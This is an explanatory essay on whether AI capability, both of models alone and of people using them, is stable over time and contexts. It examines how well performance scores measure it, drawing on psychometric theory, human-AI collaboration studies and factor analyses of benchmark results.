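# Is AI capability stable across contexts and time, and can observed performance measure it?

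## The two assumptions and the measurement terms they need

An AI capability is what an AI system, or a person working with one, would succeed at under stated conditions. Performance is the observed result on particular tasks, on a particular day, with a particular version of the software. Employers, schools, AI companies and regulators routinely infer capability from performance because they cannot observe capability directly. Psychologists have inferred human abilities in the same way for over a century, and they have learned a good deal about how the inference goes wrong.

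Suppose a worker does a set of office tasks with an AI assistant and gets 85% of them right, and the employer concludes that the worker is good with AI. That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the worker has a lasting ability, which will still be there next month, on other tasks and with a different assistant. The second is that the 85% is a usable proxy for that ability, meaning an observed quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe.

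The first assumption is false if the workers who rank highest in March are scattered through the middle of the ranking in June, or if those who do well with one assistant do no better than anyone else with another. Lasting can mean keeping one's rank or keeping one's level, and a worker can do one without the other. The second assumption is false if the score came from something other than the worker's capability. For example, the worker may have pasted each task into the assistant and sent back whatever came out. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) says that in such a case "the score measures the AI".

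Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A worker may have a durable skill that an easy test fails to measure because everybody passes. Or a test may accurately measure a skill that the worker loses within months. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a framework for learning with AI, sets the rule that a demonstration establishes what a person can do at the time of assessment, and that a claim about retention needs a later assessment.

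### An AI system alone and a person using one

People ascribe capability both to AI systems working alone and to people using them, and often conflate the two, though a medical experiment shows how widely they can differ. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) to consult, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than the groups using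 LLMs.

The transcripts show two reasons for much of the difference. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of what the model needed. Second, many users didn't include the model's correct suggestion in their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind today's, so the size of the gap may have changed, but users still have to describe the situation to the model and then use its reply.

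People using a model can also do better than the model does alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, into conversations between people and two LLMs. It found that a model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed those data. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. Yet using Llama raised people's results by an estimated 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o, and people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. An assistant's benchmark score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what its users will achieve.

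The person's score also depends on the AI in a simpler way. A worker who accepts everything the assistant offers will score 85% if the assistant is right on 85% of the tasks. If the firm switches to an assistant that is right on 60%, the worker will score 60% without having changed at all. Real users are rarely that passive, but they differ in how much they defer. In a second dataset, where people saw an AI recommendation but could not discuss it, Riedl and Weidmann found that on some tasks people varied nearly as much in their deference to the AI as in their own judgement. They concluded that accuracy with AI reflects reliance as well as skill, and that it should be expected to shift with the AI's error rate.

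AI-assisted proficiency is how well a person does tasks when an AI system is available, and unassisted ability is how well the same person does them without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that predictions based on assisted performance on logic puzzles were too high for people who had asked for the AI's help and then had to work without it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes the general point that performance with AI available is not enough to determine the capability observable afterwards.

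### Constructs and what stands in for them

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a psychological construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anyone who names a construct is committed to predicting that people with that attribute will, with some stated probability, act in a certain way in a certain situation.

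By that standard, "good with AI" commits the employer to very little so far. It could mean that the worker catches the assistant's mistakes, or that the finished work is good, whoever or whatever produced it. Peh and colleagues define it as the person's contribution, meaning the difference that their judgement, actions and knowledge of how to work with AI make to the joint product, along with their ownership of it. On that definition, 85% from pasting is a bad measurement. An employer who only wants finished work could take the 85% at face value, but would have learned mostly about the assistant, since anyone could have done the pasting.

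When a statistician models the scores, a latent variable stands for the construct. The statistician infers this variable from the pattern of results because it cannot be recorded directly. Labelling this term in the equation "AI skill" does not show that it matches the construct, which is an idea about people.

Reliability is whether a tester who measured again would get much the same scores. Validity is whether the scores support what somebody wants to conclude from them.

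The classical model of test scores handles reliability with one line:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the observed score, $T$ the "true score" and $E$ the error. "True" is a misleading word for it. $T$ is the average score the worker would get over endless repetitions of the same test, with all memory of it wiped in between, and $E$ is whatever separates today's score from that average. (Generalizability theory, a later development, splits $E$ by source, such as the tasks, the AI model, the marker and the day.) Because the errors average zero and do not correlate with $T$, the variance of the observed scores across a group is the variance of $T$ plus the variance of $E$. Reliability is the share that belongs to $T$:

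$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}$$

Suppose the scores of a group of applicants have a variance of 100, of which 80 is variance in true scores, so reliability is 0.8. The remaining 20 is error, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so an observed 85 is compatible with a true score from roughly 76 to 94. If a more uniform group, whose true scores have a variance of only 20, takes the same test, reliability drops to 0.5.

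The definition of $T$ does not require it to reflect skill, so a reliable score can measure the wrong thing. Suppose every candidate pastes all of a hundred tasks into an assistant and submits the output. Half use an assistant that is right 85% of the time, and half use one that is right 60% of the time. Their true scores are then 85 and 60, with a variance of about 156. Chance over a hundred independent tasks adds an error variance of about 18. Reliability is therefore 156/174, or about 0.9, which many test users would accept, even though the scores contain no information about the candidates except which assistant they used.

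Peh and colleagues call this fault construct-irrelevant variance, the psychologist Samuel Messick's term for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. A test can also leave out part of the construct. For example, if the assistant happens to make no mistakes on the chosen tasks, the test cannot show who would have caught one.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Scores on a second pasting test would agree well with scores on the first, but the ratings of a supervisor who watched the candidates work for a week might not agree with either.

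Cronbach and Meehl use an imagined test of proneness to anxiety to illustrate the kind of evidence that would help show what a test measures. The test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, as it should if it measures anxiety. This is called convergent validity. The test hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, so we can fairly safely reject the idea that it instead measures academic aspiration. This is called discriminant validity.

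The discriminant half is easy to forget, and a test can fail on it badly. Campbell and Fiske cite 1936 data on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each correlated at .31 to .48 with the matching subtest from a test of ordinary mental alertness. The scores gave no sign of a social intelligence separate from ordinary intelligence. Skill with AI could likewise turn out to be indistinguishable from ordinary intelligence.

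Philosophers disagree about what validity belongs to. On one account it is a feature of the instrument, which is valid if, for example, the attribute causes the scores. On the other it is a feature of the interpretation that somebody puts on the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, think the two are compatible and work with the second, which they write as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

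The measurement $M$, together with added assumptions $A$, supports the inference $I$. This formula is meant for machine-learning benchmarks, but it also fits the employer's case. If the tasks were a fair and large enough sample, the 85% supports a conclusion about how this worker would do on more tasks of the same kind with the same assistant. Concluding that the worker is "good with AI" requires more assumptions, and the employer has not written any of them down.

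### Item response theory

The classical model has an awkward feature: $T$ belongs to one particular test. Getting 85% on an easy set of tasks and 85% on a hard set are different achievements, and $X = T + E$ has no term for the difference. Item response theory deals with this by modelling each task, or item, separately. In its two-parameter logistic form, the probability that a person succeeds on an item is

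$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the latent variable, the person's level of whatever the items have in common. It is usually scaled so that the average person is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, $b$, is the value of $\theta$ at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with $\theta$ near $b$.

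If every task in the worker's test had $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, an 85% chance of success would correspond to a $\theta$ of about 1.16, a little over one standard deviation above average. On tasks with the same $a$ but $b = 1$, the formula gives the same worker a 56% chance of success. The score drops by 29 points while $\theta$ stays the same. In this sense, a capability could be stable while performance varies.

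The curve does not settle what $\theta$ is. Fitted to the candidates who pasted everything, it would sort them by which assistant they used. The plain curve also falls towards zero for people with little skill, but once AI can pass an item by itself, the curve levels off at the AI floor, the chance of passing by the best low-effort strategy. Riedl and Weidmann give each person two latent variables, one for working alone and one, which they call collaborative ability, for working with AI. The test-taker can also be an AI model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fits latent-variable models to the benchmark results of LLMs.

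### Who relies on the two assumptions

Employers have begun to hire on these two assumptions. Candidates must now prove how they would use AI tools, even for non-technical roles, according to The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026). Some commercial coding assessments let candidates use an AI assistant during the test, but Peh and colleagues, whose own framework underlies a test of AI use, found no published validation of any of these assessments.

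The OECD and the European Commission have an AI literacy framework, and the OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international survey of school students. Peh and colleagues point out that such frameworks describe what people should be able to do but do not by themselves measure it. Most existing instruments do not observe what people do either. A 2024 review that they cite found 16 AI literacy scales, of which three were performance-based.

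The habit is older among AI developers. Kearns observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, and that policymakers rely on those results to understand current systems. Users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can file taxes or price insurance, and they have little interest in any particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns also warns that misplaced estimates can cause medical harm if somebody deploys a system too early. A figure like the 94.9% that Bean and colleagues recorded for models working alone would tempt a health service to do so.

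## Deciding what stability a capability claim requires

An employer who calls a worker "good with AI" leaves open for how long, with which assistants and on which tasks. Some writers think a capability must, by definition, persist from one test to the next. Others treat durability as something to find out. If a worker does well in March and badly in June, the second group could say the worker had a capability and lost it, while the first would say the worker never had one.

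### Stability by definition

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) includes stability in its definition of capabilities. It treats them as dispositions, meaning stable features of a system that consist in what it would do under given conditions. For example, a wine glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf, because it would probably break if someone hit it hard enough. Similarly, an AI system is capable at mathematics if it would probably answer hard questions correctly when asked.

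The account makes three commitments. The first is a causal basis: something about the system combines with something about the context to produce the behaviour, as the make-up of the glass and the force of the blow produce the breakage. The second is that dispositions come in degrees. The third is comparability, so that one system can be more capable than another even if nobody has tested the two in identical contexts. Voudouris and colleagues write the quantity to measure as

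$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour, such as a correct answer, $\pi$ is the set of contextual features that affect it, such as the number of digits in an addition problem, and $\theta$ is whatever the system itself contributes. A tester holds the system fixed, varies $\pi$ and records how the probability of $v$ changes.

A single percentage falls well short of this. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone with no theory of heat who dips a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several tubes of unknown liquid into a cup of tea. Five of the eight react, so the person concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to give a higher figure, but so might a different set of eight objects.

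The item response curve has the right form, with difficulty in place of $\pi$. But AI researchers usually infer difficulty from the results. They count an item as hard because many systems failed it, and a system as able because it passed items that others failed. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular. They want the tester to say beforehand what makes a task demanding and to measure that independently of performance.

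Some definitions of human skill with AI also require stability. *The AI Pyramid (2026)*, a framework for workforce skills, defines its basic capability by how people habitually use, question and govern AI "across diverse contexts", so a worker who used an assistant very well once, on one kind of task, would not qualify.

Such definitions cannot provide evidence that any worker has a stable capability. Suppose the worker scores 85% in March and 60% in June on similar tasks with the same assistant. If stability is part of the meaning, the drop shows that the March test measured something other than a capability. We would still have to observe workers over time to find out whether any of them has the stable property.

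A defender of the March claim might reply that the worker still had the capability in June but something interfered with its use. Cognitive scientists allow for this by distinguishing competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs but fails a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confuses her. The reply is legitimate, but it can be used to defend any capability claim against a failed test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that such explanations need independent support, which researchers rarely provide even for humans.

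Independent support sometimes exists. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a base model (one without the later training that makes a chatbot) may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings of the text. For the worker in June, the equivalent might be a log showing that the assistant was offline for half the session, whereas "a bad day" inferred from the bad score would not be independent support.

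Requiring testers to specify $\pi$ in advance protects the dispositional account from the same abuse, because it would count against the hypothesis if a system's success bore no steady relation to the chosen demands. However, Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models. Their account tells researchers how to look for a stable capability, but researchers still have to do most of that work.

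### How long a capability has to last

None of the three commitments concerns duration. A glass can be fragile on Monday and tough on Tuesday if someone tempers it in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) includes a time in the standard formula: a thing is soluble at a given moment if it would dissolve when put in water at that moment.

Philosophers have also devised cases in which the test itself changes the disposition. In one, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire will find a current, even though it is dead the rest of the time. A mild version of this happens in ordinary assessments when a worker learns to use the assistant during the first ten tasks, and so acquires some of the skill the test was supposed to detect.

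It therefore seems reasonable to treat how long a capability lasts as an empirical question. A girl who speaks Portuguese at eight, moves abroad and cannot follow a conversation in it at thirty still had the capability at eight. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and makes it monotonic, meaning that more of it never lowers the chance of success. This definition requires a capability to apply across tasks but sets no minimum duration. Short-lived capabilities also pose no special problem for statisticians. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, mention Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from educational software that treats a learner's mastery as changing over time.

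A capability still requires more than one success. The conditional analysis of model abilities, a philosophical account of what it takes for a machine-learning model to be able to do something, explains why. A program that picked every word at random would eventually print a correct proof, but nobody would say it could prove theorems. Even reliably correct answers can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding the numbers.

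On this account, a model has an ability if, under some background conditions, such as a way of phrasing the question, it reliably succeeds across questions of that kind whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. One way to check that explanation is to alter the input. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 becomes 24 and keep it when the word "plus" replaces the "+" sign.

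The claim that a model has an ability requires stability across questions and wordings, but not over long periods, so an afternoon of testing could establish it. Success under one favourable set of conditions is enough, so a model that can do a task only when an expert writes the prompt has the ability, even if most of its users never see it. A hospital or a bank needs the narrower claim that the model succeeds under the conditions its own staff will create.

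The conditional analysis identifies a language model by its parameters and architecture, so a model with different parameters is a different model. Keeping the version and instructions fixed (pinning the model) therefore removes most of the ways its capabilities could change. A product, however, may run a different model every few months under the same name. Workers can't be pinned, and they learn, forget and get bored, so how long a skill will last is much less certain for a worker than for a pinned model.

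### Capabilities that belong to a person and a tool together

The capability may also belong to the worker and the assistant together rather than to the worker alone. Researchers on distributed cognition study thinking that is spread across people and equipment. Edwin Hutchins described how a navy crew fixes a ship's position by passing bearings between lookouts, instruments and a chart, so that no one person does the whole calculation. Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998 and argued that a tool can be part of one person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses in a notebook and consults it much as other people consult their memory. If the assistant plays the same role for the worker as the notebook does for Otto, "good with AI" describes the worker and the assistant together.

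A disposition may be unstable even when the thing that has it doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key that is disposed to open his front door. If the lock is replaced, the key loses that disposition, although nothing about the key has changed. One response is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. Jennifer McKitrick rejects that response and argues that many dispositions, such as vulnerability and visibility, depend on a thing's surroundings. Park disputes both her definition and her examples.

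If a firm switches to a new AI assistant, a worker's habits may suit the old one but not the new one. We could then say that the worker has lost a capability, or that the worker still has a capability with the old type of assistant, which nobody uses any more. Both descriptions predict the same scores. But the employer needs to know which one "capability" refers to, because a claim made in March, before the switch, is now false under the first description and true but useless under the second.

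In such cases, Voudouris and colleagues ask the tester to specify first which system is being measured. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, but the glass and box together are not, or not very. They apply this to tests of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, such as hacking a computer system. The result depends on the people's skill, motivation and teamwork as well as on the AI, so it is unclear whose property the test measures. A tester can treat a worker and an assistant as one system, as long as the conclusions are only about that system. A finding about the pair does not justify predictions about how the worker will do with another assistant, or with an updated version of the same one.

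Another problem with taking Otto as the model for AI use is that Clark and Chalmers thought it important that he trusts his notebook automatically. A worker who trusts an assistant that way is close to the one who pastes in the task and sends back the result. The better an assistant meets this condition for being part of someone's mind, the less that person checks it, and checking is a large part of what most people mean by skill with AI.

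Philosophers distinguish a general ability from the specific ability to exercise it here and now. A tennis player without a racket has the general ability to play tennis but not the specific one. Similarly, a worker can keep a general AI-assisted proficiency through an afternoon when the assistant is down. But that proficiency would count as the worker's own only if it also survived a switch to a different assistant.

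### Scores with no single cause behind them

When people speak of a lasting capability, they usually imply that one thing in the worker produces all the scores. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that interpreting latent-variable models consistently requires realism about the latent variable, meaning that $\theta$ exists and does not just summarise the data. Differences in $\theta$ can then cause differences in scores. They limited this causal claim to differences between people. The standard models do not show that $\theta$ has any effect within one person, and drawing that conclusion requires a model of what happens within individuals.

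The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within each subject. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. Whoever is right, evidence that a group's best users of AI stay the best is not yet evidence that any one of them has a quantity that stays constant.

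In a formative model, causation runs the other way, from the indicators to the attribute. *Formative and Reflective Models* illustrates this with socioeconomic status, which researchers compose from education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood. Earning more raises a person's socioeconomic status, not the reverse. "Good with AI" could be a composite of the same kind, made of clear instructions, knowledge of the subject and some suspicion of confident answers. Principal components are weighted totals that condense many measurements into a few, and Borsboom (2006) similarly says that their indicators "cause" them only in the way that item scores "cause" a sum score.

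In a network model, the parts act on one another. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) count such causal systems as legitimate alternatives to a common cause. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a network model of intelligence in which mental abilities correlate because each helps the others develop, without a general ability causing them all. Skill with AI might grow the same way. A worker who checks answers learns which instructions lead to mistakes, writes better instructions and then has more time for checking.

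Capability can still be stable under these views, but the explanation would be different. A composite can stay level because its ingredients do, or because one rises as another falls. A network can be steady for years while its parts support one another, then deteriorate when the worker stops doing one of them. A single common cause could also disappear within a month. Steady scores are therefore poor evidence for a single cause, and the lack of one gives little reason to expect scores to vary.

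A model's good fit does not show which of them is correct either. According to *Formative and Reflective Models*, the Rasch model, an item response model in which every item has the same slope, describes only associations, so it cannot distinguish a common cause from a composite. An experiment is more likely to distinguish them. Suppose an employer trains workers only in checking. If their instructions also improve some weeks later, that would be evidence for a network in which checking improves the other skills. If only their checking improves, the overall score will still rise, because checking is part of the total.

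### Stable capability with changing performance

If all tasks have item response curves with slope $a = 1$, a worker with ability $\theta = 1$ succeeds on 73% of tasks of difficulty $b = 0$ and 27% of tasks of difficulty $b = 2$. Performance drops by 46 points even though $\theta$ hasn't changed. Performance can also stay the same when $\theta$ changes. If $\theta$ falls to 0 but the employer assigns easier tasks, with $b = -1$, the worker still succeeds 73% of the time.

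A stable $\theta$ therefore predicts a pattern of scores that a retest can contradict. If the worker comes back in June and gets 50% of the easier tasks and 12% of the harder ones, both results point to a $\theta$ of 0, and the capability has declined. If the results are 73% and 50%, the easier tasks imply a $\theta$ of 1 and the harder ones a $\theta$ of 2. No single value fits both results, which suggests that the relationship between people and the tasks has changed. This could happen if a new version of the assistant does the difficult part by itself.

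With AI systems, the context shifts performance as well as the difficulty. Jo and Wilson extend the classical model of a score to

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the observed result on item $i$ and $\theta_i$ the underlying capability on it. The other terms stand for the effects of wording ($s$), of settings such as the randomness of the output ($r$) and of the surrounding conversation or instructions ($g$), with $\epsilon_i$ for chance. Only chance averages out when a tester repeats the same test. To recover $\theta_i$, Jo and Wilson have to assume that the effects of wording average zero over all the natural ways of putting the question. Without that assumption nobody could separate the capability from the wording.

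The tester decides how to treat the effects of wording, though this decision looks like a discovery. Averaging over many wordings treats their effects as noise around a stable capability, while using one wording throughout makes its effect part of the score. Jo and Wilson conclude that a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what being capable at the task means.

### Rank, level and structure

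Stability over time can mean three things, and the same data can show one kind without showing another. In this invented example, five people take a test with two halves, each marked out of 50. One half measures how well they frame tasks for an assistant, and the other measures how well they catch its mistakes.

| Person | March: framing | March: checking | March: total | June: framing | June: checking | June: total |
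|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 41 | 39 | 80 | 45 | 47 | 92 |
| Boris | 34 | 36 | 70 | 50 | 32 | 82 |
| Carla | 30 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 47 | 72 |
| Dev | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Esme | 19 | 21 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 52 |

The totals show perfect rank stability, since all five keep their places, but no level stability, since everyone gained 12 points. If everyone in a group stays at exactly the same level, the ranks must also stay the same, but one person's rank can fall while their level does not. If Carla had stayed at 60 while the others improved, she would have dropped to fourth without getting any worse.

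Changes in level are also easier to miss than changes in rank. If a statistician rescales $\theta$ on each occasion so that the average person is at 0, a gain or loss that everyone shares disappears from the results. To detect it, both tests must include some of the same tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks must be known.

Structural stability concerns how the parts of the score relate to one another and to other things. Framing and checking had a correlation of .97 in March, so the total was a good guide to either, but in June their correlation is zero. Boris still has a higher total than Carla, but an employer who chose by total would now pick the wrong person to catch the assistant's mistakes. The total has lost what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that the same score no longer represents the same amount of the construct on both occasions. This makes even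 the 12-point gain hard to interpret.

Real data show a similar pattern, in which average levels stay stable but the relationships between measures change. In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to find recurring habits in people's sessions with AI and to score each session on them. One dataset covered 171 students who used an LLM tutor in a university course over two semesters. Average scores on most habits stayed fairly level through the semester. Adding ten of these habits to students' earlier marks explained a further 13.6% of the variance in exam results in autumn 2024, but in spring 2025 the gain was 5.5% and not statistically significant. When the researchers applied the models fitted in one semester to the other, three of four predicted exam results less well than earlier marks alone.

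The habits looked steady across the two semesters, but their connection with results did not carry over. The semesters had different students, assignments and exams, so the comparison is between groups and does not follow one group over time. The level averages also cannot show whether individual students swapped places.

Ikram and colleagues decline to call these habits skills, because a skill should improve with practice and generalise across tasks. By that standard, a lack of improvement over a semester is evidence against a skill, though it would support the view that capability is a fixed trait. They also offer more ordinary explanations: users got no feedback on how they worked with AI, and the records may cover too short a period to show learning.

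### Choosing a claim

The stability a capability claim must include depends on the decision it supports. A firm choosing one of twenty applicants needs their ranking to stay the same with the assistants it is likely to buy, for the year or two before it next reviews the post. All twenty can improve as long as their order doesn't change. A clinic that lets a nurse assess patients with an AI system needs the nurse to stay above a certain level on both rare and common cases until the next check, regardless of how other nurses perform. An agency filling a desk for a week only needs the capability to last that week with one pinned model. A ministry that compares this year's school-leavers with those of five years ago needs the structure of the capability to stay the same, or the difference between the averages will have no clear meaning.

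The employer with the 85% score could make any of these claims about the worker. A claim covering every assistant for ten years would be the most useful and by far the hardest to support. Before looking for evidence, the employer has to choose which kind of stability to claim, over which contexts, for how long and for which decision.

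## Testing the assumptions on an AI system working alone

If the two assumptions hold anywhere, they should hold for an AI system working alone, because it is easier to test than a worker. A tester can give a model thousands of questions in an afternoon, clear its memory after each one and run the same version again a month later. Researchers have run thousands of models on the same benchmarks, so they have plenty of data for finding a lasting capability if there is one.

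### Capabilities behind benchmark scores

If several benchmarks all measure skill in mathematics, their scores should agree with one another more closely than they agree with history scores. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human tests, looks for such patterns with the model

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores, and $f$ is the model's levels on a smaller number of latent variables, called factors. $L$ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each benchmark. The term $e$ covers chance and anything specific to one benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. The analyst sees only the scores and estimates the rest from their correlations.

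For example, an algebra benchmark might have a loading of 0.8 on one factor and 0.1 on another. If a model is one standard deviation above average on the first factor and half a standard deviation below average on the second, its expected algebra score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5), or 0.75 standard deviations above average.

A factor in the equation need not be a capability. If children aged five to fifteen all took the same tests in reading, arithmetic and drawing, the older children would do better on all three, so a factor analysis would find one large factor that was mostly age. A language model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), can produce a factor in the same way. If every benchmark correlated 0.8 with size and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, any two would still correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the analysis would find one strong factor.

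Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models, ranging in size from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 groups of multiple-choice puzzles in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between groups was also 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

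A plain factor model of these data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the puzzles' shared variance. The logarithm of model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Earlier studies had found something similar. Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models, named their dominant factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that such factors are largely stand-ins for size.

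A rival method, observational scaling laws, condenses the scores into principal components and uses those to predict results on new tasks. It has no term for $e$, so the quirks of each benchmark end up in the capability estimates. Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error term and adds size as an influence on the capabilities themselves. In simplified form:

$$f = w \log n + \epsilon, \qquad x' = Lf + e$$

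The number of parameters is $n$, and $w$ is how much each capability grows with it. Two models of the same size can differ in capability, which $\epsilon$ accounts for. The scores $x'$ are on a transformed scale because, as models grow, accuracy starts at the rate that guessing would achieve, climbs and then levels off near 100%, rather than rising in a straight line.

This model has three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first rises earliest as AI models get larger and affects tasks such as counting objects and reading tables. The second affects tasks involving sarcasm or judgements about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest AI models and affects tasks with many steps to keep track of. Kearns concludes that these are interpretable capabilities and that the single general factor was an illusion.

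The results support a weaker conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size had almost no further effect on the split. Adding size improved two indices that reward fit and penalise complexity, but it slightly worsened a standard measure of misfit, from 0.062 to 0.068. Size still explains between 38% and 55% of the differences on each of the three factors.

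The structured model's predictive advantage is also uncertain. Kearns hid one group of puzzles at a time, estimated each AI model's capabilities from the other 18 groups and predicted the top fifth of scores on the hidden group. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model predicted better on 12 of the 19 groups, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of its average advantage over principal components came from a single group.

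A factor's correlation with model size doesn't discredit it, since larger models may really be more capable, just as older children really do read better. About half of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor was unrelated to size, so the factor isn't merely a stand-in for size. There is decent evidence that something general lies behind these scores, but much less evidence that anyone has found the right way to divide it up.

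### A separate capability for paid work

Companies choosing a model usually care more about office work than about puzzles. Some leaderboards now include "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional tasks, work at a computer's command line or customer service. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether these benchmarks measure anything that ordinary ones don't. Zhu used a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It covered 421 configurations, each a model at one setting for how long it reasons, and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

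Developers now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release date in place of size. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on it. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points narrowly missed the pass mark of 15, but its uncertainty interval ran from −5 to 33 points, so its true size remains very uncertain.

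Zhu then ran a structural test of whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. The usual safeguard is to keep only factors that are stronger than those found in a table of random numbers of the same shape. Only one factor met this standard, with or without the adjustment for date. The second had a strength of 0.91, compared with 1.57 for random data. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks did cluster on one of them, but the estimates were very imprecise.

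The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain was small, but its uncertainty interval excluded zero. Several factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

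Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be strong to be distinguished from noise, but even a weak one can slightly improve predictions. Anyone who claims that a benchmark is valid should therefore say which test it passed.

Neither test shows a separate capability for paid work. The three factors improved predictions slightly more, on average, for the eight other benchmarks than for the four economic ones, so what the plain average misses isn't specific to economic tasks. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he still used the other three to predict its scores. Finding out whether the economic group adds anything would require hiding all four at once or comparing their scores with real work.

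### Rating tasks instead of comparing models

A more basic objection, which Kearns also raises, is that all these factors depend on which models are in the data. Developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and the population of models changes far faster than any human population. A model whose answers never change could be well above average among the models of 2024 and well below average among those of 2026. If a leaderboard dropped its small models, size would vary less, and any factor that reflected size would shrink even though no model had changed.

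Decisions about what to count as a separate model have the same effect. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the first factor's share of the variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid the problem by rating the tasks. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has a written rubric for each level. A language model applies the rubrics to every question. The researchers then plot how often the model being tested succeeds at each level, and define its ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

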